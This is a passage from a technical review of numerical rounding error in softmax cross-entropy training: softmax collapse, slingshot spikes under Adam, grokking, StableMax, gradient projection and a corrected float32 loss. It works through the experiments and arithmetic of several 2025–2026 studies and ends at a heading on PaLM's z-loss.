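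They also imitated the collapse by removing the gradient of the correct class, from epoch 6,000 on, in a network that was learning to generalise. Its progress stopped in much the same way, which shows that losing this gradient can by itself stop learning.

Their replacement for softmax, StableMax, turns logits into probabilities with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

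StableMax gives each class the probability $s(z_c) / \sum_j s(z_j)$. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the values of $s$ are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class gets 98% and the loss is 0.02, compared with 0.00000003 under softmax. With StableMax, networks grokked on three tasks without weight decay, in settings where networks trained with softmax stayed at chance.

The norm of the weights rose substantially in these runs, so rising norms need not prevent a network from generalising. StableMax does not limit the logits either. The logits would have to be about 8,100 and −8,100 to reach the loss of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ in the softmax example. Barron and colleagues later measured margins in the thousands with StableMax, and lower accuracy than with their corrected loss.

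The second remedy targets the growth itself. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network had fitted its data, updates to the output layer pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine of up to 0.9, and so mostly lengthened them. Their method removes the part of the gradient $g$ that is parallel to the weights $\theta$:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

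For example, if the weights are (3, 4), with norm 5, and the gradient is (−1, −1), the projected gradient is (−0.16, 0.12). A step with a learning rate of 0.1 would increase the norm to 5.14 with the original gradient, but only to 5.00004 with the projected one. The method slows the growth of the norm but does not limit it.

SGD with gradient projection reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps on subtraction modulo 113, without first memorising the training data. On addition, AdamW with projection was faster than the best weight decay setting. Results on ordinary tasks were more mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen data for an 18-layer image network and for GPT-2 small, a language model. For text, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the five most likely.

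| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.17 | 59.98 | 69.33 | 60.48 |
| StableMax | 87.01 | 60.63 | 65.87 | 51.85 |
| Softmax with gradient projection | 87.22 | 62.69 | 68.95 | 59.64 |

StableMax lowered scores by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on text, which makes it more useful as a test of the theory than as a replacement for softmax. Projection lowered scores by less than a point on each and raised the CIFAR-100 score by 2.7 points.

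They also compared some simpler remedies. Dividing ordinary logits by a temperature of 100,000 only delayed the collapse. Label smoothing prevented collapse but kept the network from generalising fully. A penalty on the norm of the logits led to grokking without weight decay.

### Whether collapse causes the spikes

In an appendix, Prieto and colleagues describe how softmax collapse might cause slingshots. The zero gradients would shrink Adam's divisor, and the large update that follows would move the network out of the collapsed state. Slingshots would then help networks without weight decay to grok by preventing full collapse. They considered the evidence insufficient to establish this explanation.

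Collapse alone is not enough to cause a spike. Prieto and colleagues also trained with SGD, dividing the learning rate by the norm of the gradient so that steps did not shrink. Collapse stopped generalisation in those runs too, but they describe slingshots as an instability of adaptive optimisers only. Together with the spikes on the parabola, this suggests that Adam can produce a spike without rounding error, but that rounding error needs something like Adam's decayed divisor to produce one.

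Neither explanation fully accounts for the growth of the classifier's weights before each spike. Adam's rescaling lets weights grow steadily, by about one learning rate per step, but Liu and colleagues describe growth that is often close to exponential. They trace it to gradients that no longer add up to zero after a collapse.

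## May 2026: a feedback loop that starts from rounding error

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* left open whether softmax collapse causes slingshots. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that it does, and that it also causes the fast growth of the classifier before each spike. This reverses part of the 2022 account by Thilak and colleagues, which suggested that the classifier grows until the loss becomes strongly curved, and that this curvature then pushes the weights out of the region. In the new account, rounding error comes first and makes both the class vectors and the features grow. Slower, ordinary growth still matters, because margins have to reach about 16 before the rounding error appears.

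### The loop, step by step

When the logits are again 9, −9 and −9 and the first class is correct, standard float32 code gives the three classes gradients of 0, $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$. These gradients should sum to zero, but they sum to $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$, the total probability of the wrong classes. This total is the residual probability, $r$.

**The mean class vector moves against the features.** In exact arithmetic the gradients of the class vectors cancel, so their mean $\bar w$ never moves under gradient descent. After a collapse they add up to $r h$, where $h$ is the feature vector, and the mean over $K$ classes gets a gradient of $r h / K$. Averaged over a batch with mean feature vector $\bar h$, each step gives

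$$\bar w \leftarrow \bar w - \frac{\eta r}{K}\, \bar h$$

The mean feature is usually far from zero because many networks apply a ReLU just before the classifier, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

**The features move against the mean class vector.** The gradient with respect to the features is the sum of all class vectors, each multiplied by its logit's gradient. Split every class vector into the mean $\bar w$ and a deviation from it. If the logit gradients add up to zero, the $\bar w$ parts cancel. After a collapse, $r \bar w$ is left over. The deviations cancel when averaged over equally frequent classes, so

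$$\bar h \leftarrow \bar h - \eta r\, \bar w$$

**Each movement strengthens the other.** Suppose $\bar w$ starts at zero. The first update points $\bar w$ away from $\bar h$. The second update subtracts from $\bar h$ a vector pointing the opposite way, which makes $\bar h$ longer. The longer $\bar h$ pushes $\bar w$ further in the next step.

To find the speed, let $u = \sqrt{K}\,\bar w$. Both updates then have the same factor, $q = \eta r / \sqrt{K}$:

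$$u \leftarrow u - q\,\bar h, \qquad \bar h \leftarrow \bar h - q\,u$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that every step multiplies $\bar h - u$ by $1 + q$, and adding them shows that it multiplies $\bar h + u$ by $1 - q$. The difference therefore grows exponentially while the sum shrinks toward zero, so $\bar w$ approaches $-\bar h/\sqrt{K}$. With ten classes, the mean class vector ends up pointing opposite the mean feature, at about a third of its length.

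Liu and colleagues call this process Numerical Feature Inflation. It would explain why they saw nearly exponential growth before spikes, rather than the logarithmic growth the older theory predicts.

### How fast the loop runs, and what the proof assumes

The proof is for gradient descent, where the loop is far too slow to matter at ordinary learning rates. With ten classes, a learning rate of 0.001 and a residual probability of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, the means would need about 146 billion steps to grow tenfold. Adam makes the loop relevant because it can multiply tiny gradients by up to 100,000, including the learning rate. Tenfold growth then takes about 1,500 steps, well within the 10,000 epochs of the CIFAR-10 runs. With an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, the multiplier cannot exceed 100 and tenfold growth takes about 1.5 million steps. This may be why a larger $\epsilon$ prevented slingshots in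 2022.

The proof also relies on several assumptions about the state of the network:

- The features of each class have bunched together around their mean, and the class vectors have the symmetric arrangement that cosine logits also favour. Every example then has about the same residual probability.
- All classes are equally frequent. This is true of CIFAR-10 and of the full division table, but not of words in a text.
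- The mean feature is perpendicular to the differences between classes. Earlier work proved this for ReLU networks in the symmetric state.
- Features can move freely, as if they were weights themselves. Liu and colleagues note that this may oversimplify shallow networks, in which Nanda and colleagues had trouble finding slingshots.
- The residual probability changes much more slowly than the two means.

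The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a network normally keeps reducing its loss. Under gradient descent the loss falls like $1/t$. If the residual probability did the same after a collapse, the means would grow only like a power of $t$. Liu and colleagues measured the residual probability and found that it fell slowly or stalled before a spike in a fully connected network, the convolutional network VGG11 and a vision transformer. In ResNet18, another convolutional network, it kept falling quickly.

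They also checked the two predictions about the means directly. The mean feature grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then rapidly, and the cosine between the mean feature and the mean class vector approached −1.

### From growth to a spike

Growth of the mean class vector cannot cause a spike directly. The vector adds the same number, $\bar w \cdot h$, to every logit of an example, so its growth changes neither the probabilities nor the margin. This number is strongly negative because the two means point in opposite directions. In the experiments, even the correct class's logit fell far below zero while the network still classified its training data correctly.

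The explanation of the trigger depends on differences between examples. An example with a smaller margin has a larger residual probability, so its features move faster along the mean direction. Eventually the examples of one class lie about as far from each other as from examples of other classes. An update that pushes two class means apart can then bring an outlier closer to the boundary. When the outlier's margin falls below the threshold, the gradient of its correct class reappears at once.

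This is the least rigorous part of the argument. The proof of exponential growth assumes that examples of one class have nearly identical features, but the trigger requires that their features are no longer nearly identical. Barron and colleagues agree that rounding breaks the zero-sum property and causes the spikes, but the cycle they describe does not require the features to grow.

Liu and colleagues estimated how large the next step would be for a single weight, with a learning rate of 0.001, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Before the spike, the average gradient was about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The returning gradient is at least $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, or 40 times larger. In units of $10^{-9}$, Adam's averages become

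$$\hat u = 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 119 = 14.6$$

$$\sqrt{\hat v} = \sqrt{0.95 \times 3^2 + 0.05 \times 119^2} = 26.8$$

Adam's $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ is 10 in the same units, so the step is

$$0.001 \times \frac{14.6}{26.8 + 10} \approx 0.0004$$

Measurements in the classifier agree with this. Before the spike, a typical update was about 0.00001. At the spike, the updates clustered sharply around 0.0004 and −0.0004, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing.

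The formula in the paper has $\epsilon$ inside the square root, as $\sqrt{v_t + \epsilon}$. That would make the divisor 0.0001 and the step 0.00000015, more than 2,000 times too small. The reported number fits the usual formula, which has $\epsilon$ outside the root, as in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks. The error is therefore in the notation, not the result.

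The estimate works less well for the steps before the spike. A weight with a steady gradient of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ would move by 0.00023 per step, about 20 times the observed 0.00001, so most weights must have had much smaller gradients than the average in the calculation. The estimate's dependence on $\beta_2$ can be tested. The same arithmetic gives a step of 0.001 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 0.0003 for 0.9, and Liu and colleagues report that the spikes at both settings were consistent with their calculation.

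A step of 0.0004 is less than half the learning rate, so it is not large for Adam. The norm of the features grew to about 100 in these experiments, so with 512 features, changing every weight of a class vector by 0.0004 changes a logit by at most 0.9, which cannot undo a lead of 16. Most of the damage must come from changes to the earlier layers or from later steps.

After a spike, weight norms stay roughly level, while the mean feature and the logits quickly return to their earlier size. The loop partly explains the plateau in weight norms that puzzled Thilak and colleagues, because once examples are no longer collapsed, their gradients add up to zero again and the drift stops. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the large update also disrupts an alignment between the weights and patterns in the inputs, which would shrink the features.

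### Testing the role of rounding

Liu and colleagues trained their networks with Adam and without weight decay. On CIFAR-10 they mostly trained on the full data set at every step.

In the simplest test, the weights stayed in float32 and only the logits were converted to 64-bit numbers, just before the loss was computed. The slingshots disappeared, so rounding error in the loss is necessary for them in these networks.

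Higher precision raises the threshold but does not remove the error. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, fed random logits to PyTorch's 64-bit softmax and checked whether the slopes of each probability add up to zero. The check failed at the logits 0 and 37, a margin just past the 64-bit threshold of 36.7. In the one-weight model from the section on norm growth, Adam would need about 90 billion steps to reach that threshold, so a 64-bit loss is enough in practice at the usual $\epsilon$.

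The second test left the rounding error in place and removed only its effect on the sum. At every step, Liu and colleagues subtracted the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient:

$$g_c \leftarrow g_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j g_j$$

In the example, this changes the gradients from 0, 1.52 and 1.52 (in units of $10^{-8}$) to −1.02, 0.51 and 0.51. They now add up to zero, but the gradient for the correct class is only a third of its true value, −3.05. With 97 classes it would be about 1% of the true value. The slingshots still disappeared.

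This result is the best evidence for the loop. If the missing gradient of the correct class were the whole problem, restoring such a small part of it should not have helped so much. Barron and colleagues later found that the correction has a weakness when Adam's $\epsilon$ is much smaller than usual.

Adam complicates the theory because it has a separate divisor for every weight, so its updates can move the mean class vector even when the gradients add up to zero. That movement is evidently not enough to cause slingshots, since neither the 64-bit runs nor the corrected runs had any.

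Gradients can also vanish because they are too small for float32 to store, which is a different error from losing a small number in a sum. To rule this out as the cause of the spikes, Liu and colleagues kept all logits within 100 of the largest one, where float32 can still represent the gradients, but the spikes persisted.

### Gradient descent with a step size of 100,000

Slingshots had appeared only with optimisers that rescale gradients. To test whether the rescaling itself matters, Liu and colleagues trained with Adam until the loss was exactly zero, then switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000, about the largest factor by which Adam can multiply a gradient. Gradient descent produced a spike at about the same epoch as Adam, but Adam recovered and gradient descent diverged permanently.

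So the first spike can occur without a separate divisor for each weight, as long as the steps are large enough. Adam's divisor still matters in ordinary training, because nobody would choose a learning rate that large, and it is the reason the spikes repeat.

This test does not rule out curvature as part of the trigger. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 is stable only up to a curvature of 0.00002. At a margin of 16.6 and a feature norm of 100, the curvature for a single class vector is about $6 \times 10^{-8} \times 100^2$, or 0.0006, which is 30 times that limit. Liu and colleagues argue that curvature cannot be responsible because it vanishes as the network fits its data. But their proof requires the network's derivatives to stay bounded, and the derivative of a logit with respect to its class vector is the feature vector, which is growing exponentially. Both accounts may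 therefore be partly right, with rounding error making the features grow and the longer features making the loss too curved for such large steps.

A network only 20 units wide provides better evidence that curvature alone is not the cause. In float32, its loss spiked both early and late in training. In 64-bit arithmetic the late spikes disappeared, but the early ones, which occurred while the curvature was still large, remained. The same run can therefore contain some spikes that depend on rounding error and others that don't.

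Among learning rates from 0.01 to 0.00001, the smaller ones were much more likely to lead to slingshots. This fits the loop poorly, because the loop should run more slowly at a lower learning rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger steps keep the network out of sharply curved minima, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that curvature plays no role late in training.

### Which networks spiked

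On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained a fully connected network, VGG11 with and without batch normalisation, and a vision transformer, each from five random starting points. All 20 runs had slingshots. When they used all the data at every step, spikes occurred with 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images.

ResNet18 had no spikes. This fits the theory, because its residual probability fell too fast for exponential growth, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned quickly enough to escape the unstable region. But ResNet18 is only one exception, and the explanation came from looking at the same runs. A stronger test would be to make the residual probability fall more slowly in ResNet18 and see whether spikes appear.

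### What each remedy bounds

The remedies in the 2026 experiments show that bounding the feature norm is not the same as bounding the quantity that drives the loop.

| Change | What it limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit loss | the rounding error, up to a margin of 36.7 | no slingshots |
| Forcing logit gradients to add up to zero | the drift of the mean class vector | no slingshots |
| LayerNorm before the classifier | the size of each example's features | earlier slingshots |
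| BatchNorm before the classifier | the mean feature | no slingshots |
| BatchNorm only in earlier layers | means inside the network | slingshots remain |
| Label smoothing | the margins | no slingshots, but new spikes from curvature |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ at $10^{-6}$ | Adam's multiplier, to 1,000 | fewer slingshots |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ at $10^{-5}$ | Adam's multiplier, to 100 | no slingshots |

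LayerNorm and BatchNorm both subtract a mean and rescale, but LayerNorm averages over the entries of one example's feature vector, while BatchNorm averages each entry over all the examples in a batch. Suppose two examples have features (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The entries of each already have mean zero and variance one, so LayerNorm leaves both unchanged. The mean over the two examples is (1, 0, 0, −1). This mean vector drives the feedback loop, and BatchNorm would subtract it.

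LayerNorm thus holds the features to a fixed size but lets them all turn toward a common direction. It also made the classifier's norm much larger, and the norm grew in steps, as in the 2022 experiments. Liu and colleagues explain the steps as an alternation in which the network first improves the angles between features and class vectors, then lengthens the classifier once the angles settle. They think slingshots come earlier because, with shorter features, a slight worsening of the angle is enough to push an example back below the threshold. They did not test this explanation separately, but bounding the feature norm did make training less stable.

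BatchNorm just before the classifier keeps the mean feature near zero, which removes the cause of drift in the mean class vector. The network then stayed stable with collapsed examples and a loss of exactly zero, so softmax collapse alone is not enough to cause a spike, even under Adam. However, the correct class no longer gets a gradient from the collapsed examples, so they contribute little to further learning.

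Thilak and colleagues had found that BatchNorm does not prevent slingshots, but they used it inside the convolutional layers of VGG11. Later ReLU layers make the mean feature positive again. Liu and colleagues reproduced the slingshots with the same arrangement, so the two results agree.

With ten classes and label smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.9 for the correct class and 0.011 for each of the others. The best margin is then 2.2, far below the threshold, so the rounding error never arises.

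The drawbacks of the bound are that the loss cannot fall below 0.54 in this example and the curvature no longer vanishes. The curvatures of the loss with respect to the logits add up to about 0.19 at the optimum, compared with about 0.0000001 at a margin of 16.6. This remaining curvature is a plausible cause of the new spikes that Liu and colleagues saw with label smoothing, since these appeared without the extreme margins that softmax collapse requires.

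Adding a learned constant to each class's logit made slingshots happen earlier. Liu and colleagues point out that the weights' gradients are multiplied by the feature vector, whose norm is around 100, while the constants' gradients are not, so the constants adjust more slowly than the weights. Adam removes most such differences in scale, except when gradients are below $\epsilon$, as they often are at this stage.

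### Growth without a spike

Most training uses small random batches, where the loop can run without showing in the loss. Liu and colleagues trained VGG11 on batches of 256 images for a million steps. By then about half of the examples had collapsed, with a loss of exactly zero, but there was no slingshot. The other half still had nonzero gradients for their correct classes, which kept Adam's divisor from decaying, so an example that fell back below the threshold caused only a small step.

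The collapsed half still broke the zero-sum property, and the mean feature and the logits grew rapidly late in training. Subtracting the mean class vector or adding BatchNorm before the classifier slowed this growth substantially. In the 2022 experiments, rapid growth and the decay of Adam's divisor always occurred together. This run separates them and shows that rapid growth does not produce a spike unless the divisor has also decayed.

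Small batches do not always prevent slingshots. The division network and the larger vision transformer of Thilak and colleagues spiked with batches of 512. Liu and colleagues expect spikes with small batches mainly on tasks with little noise, such as modular arithmetic, where nearly all examples can collapse together. The vision transformer result suggests a network with enough capacity can reach that state on photographs too.

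The loop also does not explain all rapid growth late in training. In a language model, where the classes are far from balanced, computing the loss in 64-bit precision made the logits grow faster instead of slower.

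## October 2026: a corrected loss function

Computing the loss with 64-bit logits prevents slingshots but takes more memory, and forcing the logit gradients to add up to zero leaves most of the correct class's gradient missing. Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that ordinary float32 code can compute both the loss and its gradients accurately if it does the steps in a different order. Their version is mathematically the same cross-entropy loss, so it has no loss floor and does not limit norms, logits or margins. Researchers can therefore use it to study the effects of norm growth without the rounding error.

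### Keeping the small number away from 1

In a softmax collapse, standard code adds the small number $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the logit margin, to 1 and loses it. The 1 comes from the correct class $t$, so the corrected code leaves that class out of the sum:

$$m = -\log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j - z_t}, \qquad \text{loss} = \text{softplus}(-m)$$

Softplus is the function $\log(1 + e^x)$. It can be computed without the troublesome addition by using log1p, a routine in numerical libraries that returns $\log(1+y)$ without first forming $1+y$. For a tiny $y$, the result is almost exactly $y$. With the logits 9, −9 and −9, the terms for the two wrong classes add up to $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$, and softplus returns this number as the loss, where the standard code returned 0.

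The gradient of the correct class has two mathematically equal forms:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Standard code uses the left side, which becomes zero in a collapse. Rounding the denominator on the right side to 1 leaves $-e^{-m}$ and changes the result by less than one part in ten million. The result stays accurate up to a margin of about 88, where $e^{-m}$ becomes too small for float32 to store.

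The new order also restores the zero-sum property. In the corrected code, the correct logit $z_t$ enters the loss only through the differences $z_j - z_t$. When the library computes the gradients, each difference adds some amount to the gradient of $z_j$ and subtracts the same amount from the gradient of $z_t$. The gradient of $z_t$ is therefore exactly the negated sum of the other gradients, however small they are. For softmax on its own, which has no correct class, the code treats the largest logit the same way.

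### Growth without spikes

In the clearest test, Barron and colleagues trained a two-layer network in float32, without weight decay, to compute $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97. They set Adam's $\epsilon$ to $10^{-16}$, 100 million times smaller than the default, which lets Adam keep taking full-sized steps long after the gradients have become tiny.

The standard and corrected losses gave nearly the same results until the network reached 61% accuracy on unseen pairs. Around step 1,250, the margin reached the float32 threshold of 16.6. With the standard loss, a spike followed and accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected loss, the margin kept climbing without a spike, and accuracy rose to 85%. On $a^3 + b$ modulo 97, a spike under the standard loss cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

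If the margin keeps rising, the norms must grow, because cosines cannot exceed 1. If all class vectors have the same norm, a margin of 30 requires that norm times the feature norm to be at least 15.

The paired runs differ only in how they round the loss, so growth past the threshold does not cause slingshots by itself. It contributes by raising the margin to the point where standard code loses the small number to rounding. With the corrected loss, the gradient keeps shrinking smoothly beyond that point, so Adam's average of the gradient and its divisor shrink together and the gradient does not suddenly return.

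Another experiment with the corrected loss provides evidence against curvature as the trigger. A transformer with 64-dimensional features learned addition modulo 31 with a learning rate of 0.001 and the same tiny $\epsilon$. In the quadratic example of Thilak and colleagues, convergence is guaranteed only for curvatures below $2\epsilon/\eta$, which is $2 \times 10^{-13}$ here. For a single weight vector and features of size 1, the curvature is about $64\,e^{-m}$, which stays above that limit until the margin $m$ reaches 33.4. The network trained smoothly at margins throughout this range.

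These tests concern only slingshots, not the spikes that Adam produces on a parabola or those that Liu and colleagues saw with label smoothing. The tests also do not include the division table of 2022, although the 64-bit loss of Liu and colleagues led to the same result in other networks.

### Where weight decay stops the margin

With weight decay, margins do not grow forever under the corrected loss. On addition modulo 31 with a decay setting of 1, they crossed 16.6 smoothly and levelled off near 18.4. Barron and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a balance between two forces in AdamW.

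At each step, AdamW moves a weight $\theta$ by the learning rate times $\hat u/(\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon)$ and shrinks it by the learning rate times $\lambda\theta$, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. Once the weights have stopped changing, the gradient $g$ is constant, so $\hat u = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$. The two movements cancel if

$$\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon} = \lambda |\theta|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |g| = \epsilon\, \frac{\lambda|\theta|}{1 - \lambda|\theta|}$$

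The learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ no longer appear. They affect how fast the network reaches this point, but not where the point is.

With $\lambda = 1$, a weight of 0.5 comes to rest when its gradient equals $\epsilon$, and a weight of 0.1 when its gradient is a ninth of $\epsilon$. Since gradients shrink like $e^{-m}$, the margin stops growing at about

$$m^\star \approx \log \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

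The approximation ignores constant factors, but these matter little inside a logarithm. A gradient nine times smaller raises the margin by only 2.2. For $\epsilon$ values of $10^{-8}$, $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-16}$, the formula predicts margins of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The experiment's final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8.

Barron and colleagues repeated the experiment with LaProp, a variant of Adam that divides the gradient before averaging it. The margin rose along the same curve in every run until it reached $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for that run's $\epsilon$, then left the curve. With $\epsilon$ set to zero, it climbed to about 81, where the gradients became too small for float32. Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's steps, so margins rose past $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and kept drifting upward.

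The equilibrium at Adam's default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, which Kingma and Ba recommended, is $8 \log 10$, or 18.4. The float32 threshold is $24 \log 2$, or 16.6, because float32 has 24 bits of precision. The two values are close only by coincidence. Because the threshold is slightly lower, a network trained with weight decay under the standard loss runs into the rounding error just before it would have reached equilibrium.

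The two values coincide when $\epsilon$ is $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-7}$ lowers the equilibrium to 16.1, and the standard loss then settles without spiking. By the same calculation, $\epsilon$ would have to exceed 0.004 in bfloat16, which would make Adam behave like gradient descent for most small gradients. In float64, any $\epsilon$ above $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ is enough.

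This does not fully explain the 2022 experiments, in which a larger $\epsilon$ removed slingshots from a network that had no weight decay and no equilibrium. An $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ slowed the growth of that network's margin once it reached about 11.5. It also limited Adam's multiplier to 100, and Liu and colleagues prefer this second explanation.

Weaker decay also raises the equilibrium margin. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight of 0.5 stops growing only when its gradient is about 200 times smaller than $\epsilon$, which adds 5.3 to the margin. Weight decay alone therefore does not guarantee that a network stays below the float32 threshold, although a network with weak decay may take very long to reach it.

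### Comparing the loss functions

Barron and colleagues compared four loss functions on addition modulo 31. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the possible pairs for 10,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1 and the full training set at every step. The table gives the accuracy on unseen pairs and the final margin, averaged over three to five random seeds.

| Loss | Format | Accuracy (%), $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-16}$ | Margin, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-16}$ |
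|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | bfloat16 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 36.8 |
| Corrected | float32 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 36.8 |
| Corrected | float64 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 36.8 |
| Standard | bfloat16 | 93.3 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Standard | float32 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 12.7 |
| Standard | float64 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
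| Zero-sum projection | float32 | 97.9 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| StableMax | float32 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 3,200 | 5,661 | 6,313 |
| StableMax | float64 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 95.6 | 3,170 | 21,252 | 2,322 |

The corrected loss reached the same margins in all three formats. The standard loss fell short of them whenever the equilibrium exceeded the format's threshold, even in float64 at the smallest $\epsilon$, where the equilibrium is 36.8 and the threshold is 36.7.

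In bfloat16 and float32, the standard loss trailed the corrected loss by 2.5 to 7 points in accuracy, but its accuracy also varied by 4 to 8 points from seed to seed. On this task, the margins are therefore stronger evidence for the correction than the accuracies.

Zero-sum projection, the method of Liu and colleagues, removed the slingshots, but accuracy fell below 50% at small $\epsilon$. This happened because the projection gives a collapsed example's correct class only 1/31 of its true gradient in this 31-class task.

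The broken sum and the missing gradient seem to cause separate problems. Restoring the sum is enough to stop the spikes, but a network also needs the missing gradient to keep learning at large margins. At the default $\epsilon$ the projection barely affected accuracy, because the margin settled at 17.0, just past the threshold.

The accuracy of StableMax stayed between 95.6% and 97.4%, no better than that of the standard loss at the smaller values of $\epsilon$.

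The team also trained networks with weight decay and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-12}$ on four tasks: addition modulo 31, addition modulo 113, and the two polynomial tasks modulo 97. The standard float32 loss spiked at the threshold on every task. Networks trained with the corrected loss matched the float64 results and reached 100% accuracy, even on $a^2 + b^2$, where the network without weight decay had reached only 85%. The correction removes the spikes but does not replace weight decay in helping networks generalise.

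### When a spike helps learning

Spikes have often looked useful. In the division experiments of Liu and colleagues, accuracy on unseen equations jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. But on $a^2 + b^2$, a single spike erased most of what the network had learned. Barron and colleagues argue that whether a spike helps or harms depends on what controls the norm of the weights.

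The 2022 slingshot experiments used LayerNorm before the output layer and no weight decay. In this setting, each spike increases the norm of the scale-invariant weights before the LayerNorm. This unintentionally lowers their effective learning rate, which can help a network settle.

Weight decay already limits the norm, so a spike isn't needed for that. On addition modulo 31, spikes only slowed learning, and networks trained with the corrected loss generalised sooner with all five seeds.

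Without LayerNorm or weight decay, larger weight norms change the logits as well as the step size, and the spike is destructive. Accuracy fell by almost 40 points on both polynomial tasks, which are in this group.

The paper's experiments directly support the last two cases. The explanation for LayerNorm is plausible, but Liu and colleagues suggest instead that spikes help by moving the network to a flatter region of the loss. One could test the two explanations by training with the corrected loss and lowering the learning rate by hand at the points where spikes used to occur. If the accidental learning-rate cuts cause the improvement, accuracy should rise in much the same way without any spikes.

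### Rounding error without large margins

Barron and colleagues found a second rounding error, which can occur without growing norms or a confident network. It arises in distillation, where a student network learns to match the probabilities of a teacher network. Standard code computes the two sets of probabilities separately and subtracts one from the other to get the gradient. When they are almost equal, the subtraction loses most of the correct digits. The two computations also use slightly different operations, so the gradient is not zero even when student and teacher have identical logits.

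To measure the effect, the team copied a teacher that had learned addition modulo 53 perfectly, then trained the copy against the original for 2,000 steps with Adam. The true gradient was zero, so the copy's weights should not have changed. The team divided all logits by a temperature of 4, which kept the margins below the bfloat16 threshold and ruled out softmax collapse.

In bfloat16, the false gradient was around $10^{-3}$, and the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy. In float32, it was around $10^{-8}$, about the size of Adam's $\epsilon$, and the student's probabilities briefly jumped away from the teacher's, then returned to within a small error. In float64, it was too small to change the weights. A corrected loss computed from the difference between the student's and teacher's logits kept the student exactly in place in all three formats. Adam can thus turn a rounding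 error into a visible jump even when the norms do not grow.

### The first published code and the limits of the evidence

The code in the first version of the paper also had a bug. Maaz found it with property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each, for example that the gradients add up to zero. The tests detected both of the original rounding errors in standard libraries and an input on which the corrected code failed.

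The failure occurred when every logit but one was effectively minus infinity, which made the sum over the other classes, $s$, zero. The published code computed the loss as $\text{softplus}(\log s)$, and the gradient of $\log s$ at zero is infinite. Multiplying it by the zero slope of softplus gives NaN (not a number), and a single NaN in a gradient soon spreads through all the weights. Computing $\log(1+s)$ directly with log1p avoids the problem.

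This input is common in language models, whose attention layers also use softmax. These layers hide later tokens from earlier ones by setting the corresponding scores to minus infinity. The first token can attend only to itself, so all its other scores are minus infinity. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the paper. They attribute the bug to an AI agent that simplified the code for publication, and say the code behind their results never contained it.

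The more important limit is that all the experiments used small networks on modular arithmetic, where a network can become extremely confident on every training example at once. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, but they do occur. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in highly predictable phrases.

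Chen and colleagues tested the corrected loss in language models with 28 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens at a high learning rate. The outcome depended on the precision of the output layer. In the usual mixed setup, which stores the weights in float32 and multiplies them in bfloat16, all five runs with the standard loss eventually diverged, and none of the five with the corrected loss did. When the output layer's weights and Adam's averages were also stored in bfloat16, the correction only delayed divergence in all five runs.

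In both setups, the logits kept growing after the loss was corrected, and so did their rounding error. The correction cannot remove this error because it arises before the loss is computed, when the output layer multiplies features by token vectors.

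## 2022 to 2026: growing output logits in language models

Language models rarely reach the state in which slingshots occur. A slingshot needs nearly all examples to collapse together, and a model of ordinary text does not predict most tokens with near certainty. Its output logits can still grow very large, because Adam gradually shifts the average of the token vectors, which adds the same number to every logit. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but large models usually compute their logits in bfloat16, where rounding can erase the differences between logits and ruin a long run. The evidence that this shift also causes the brief spikes in large training runs is much weaker.

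### PaLM and the z-loss

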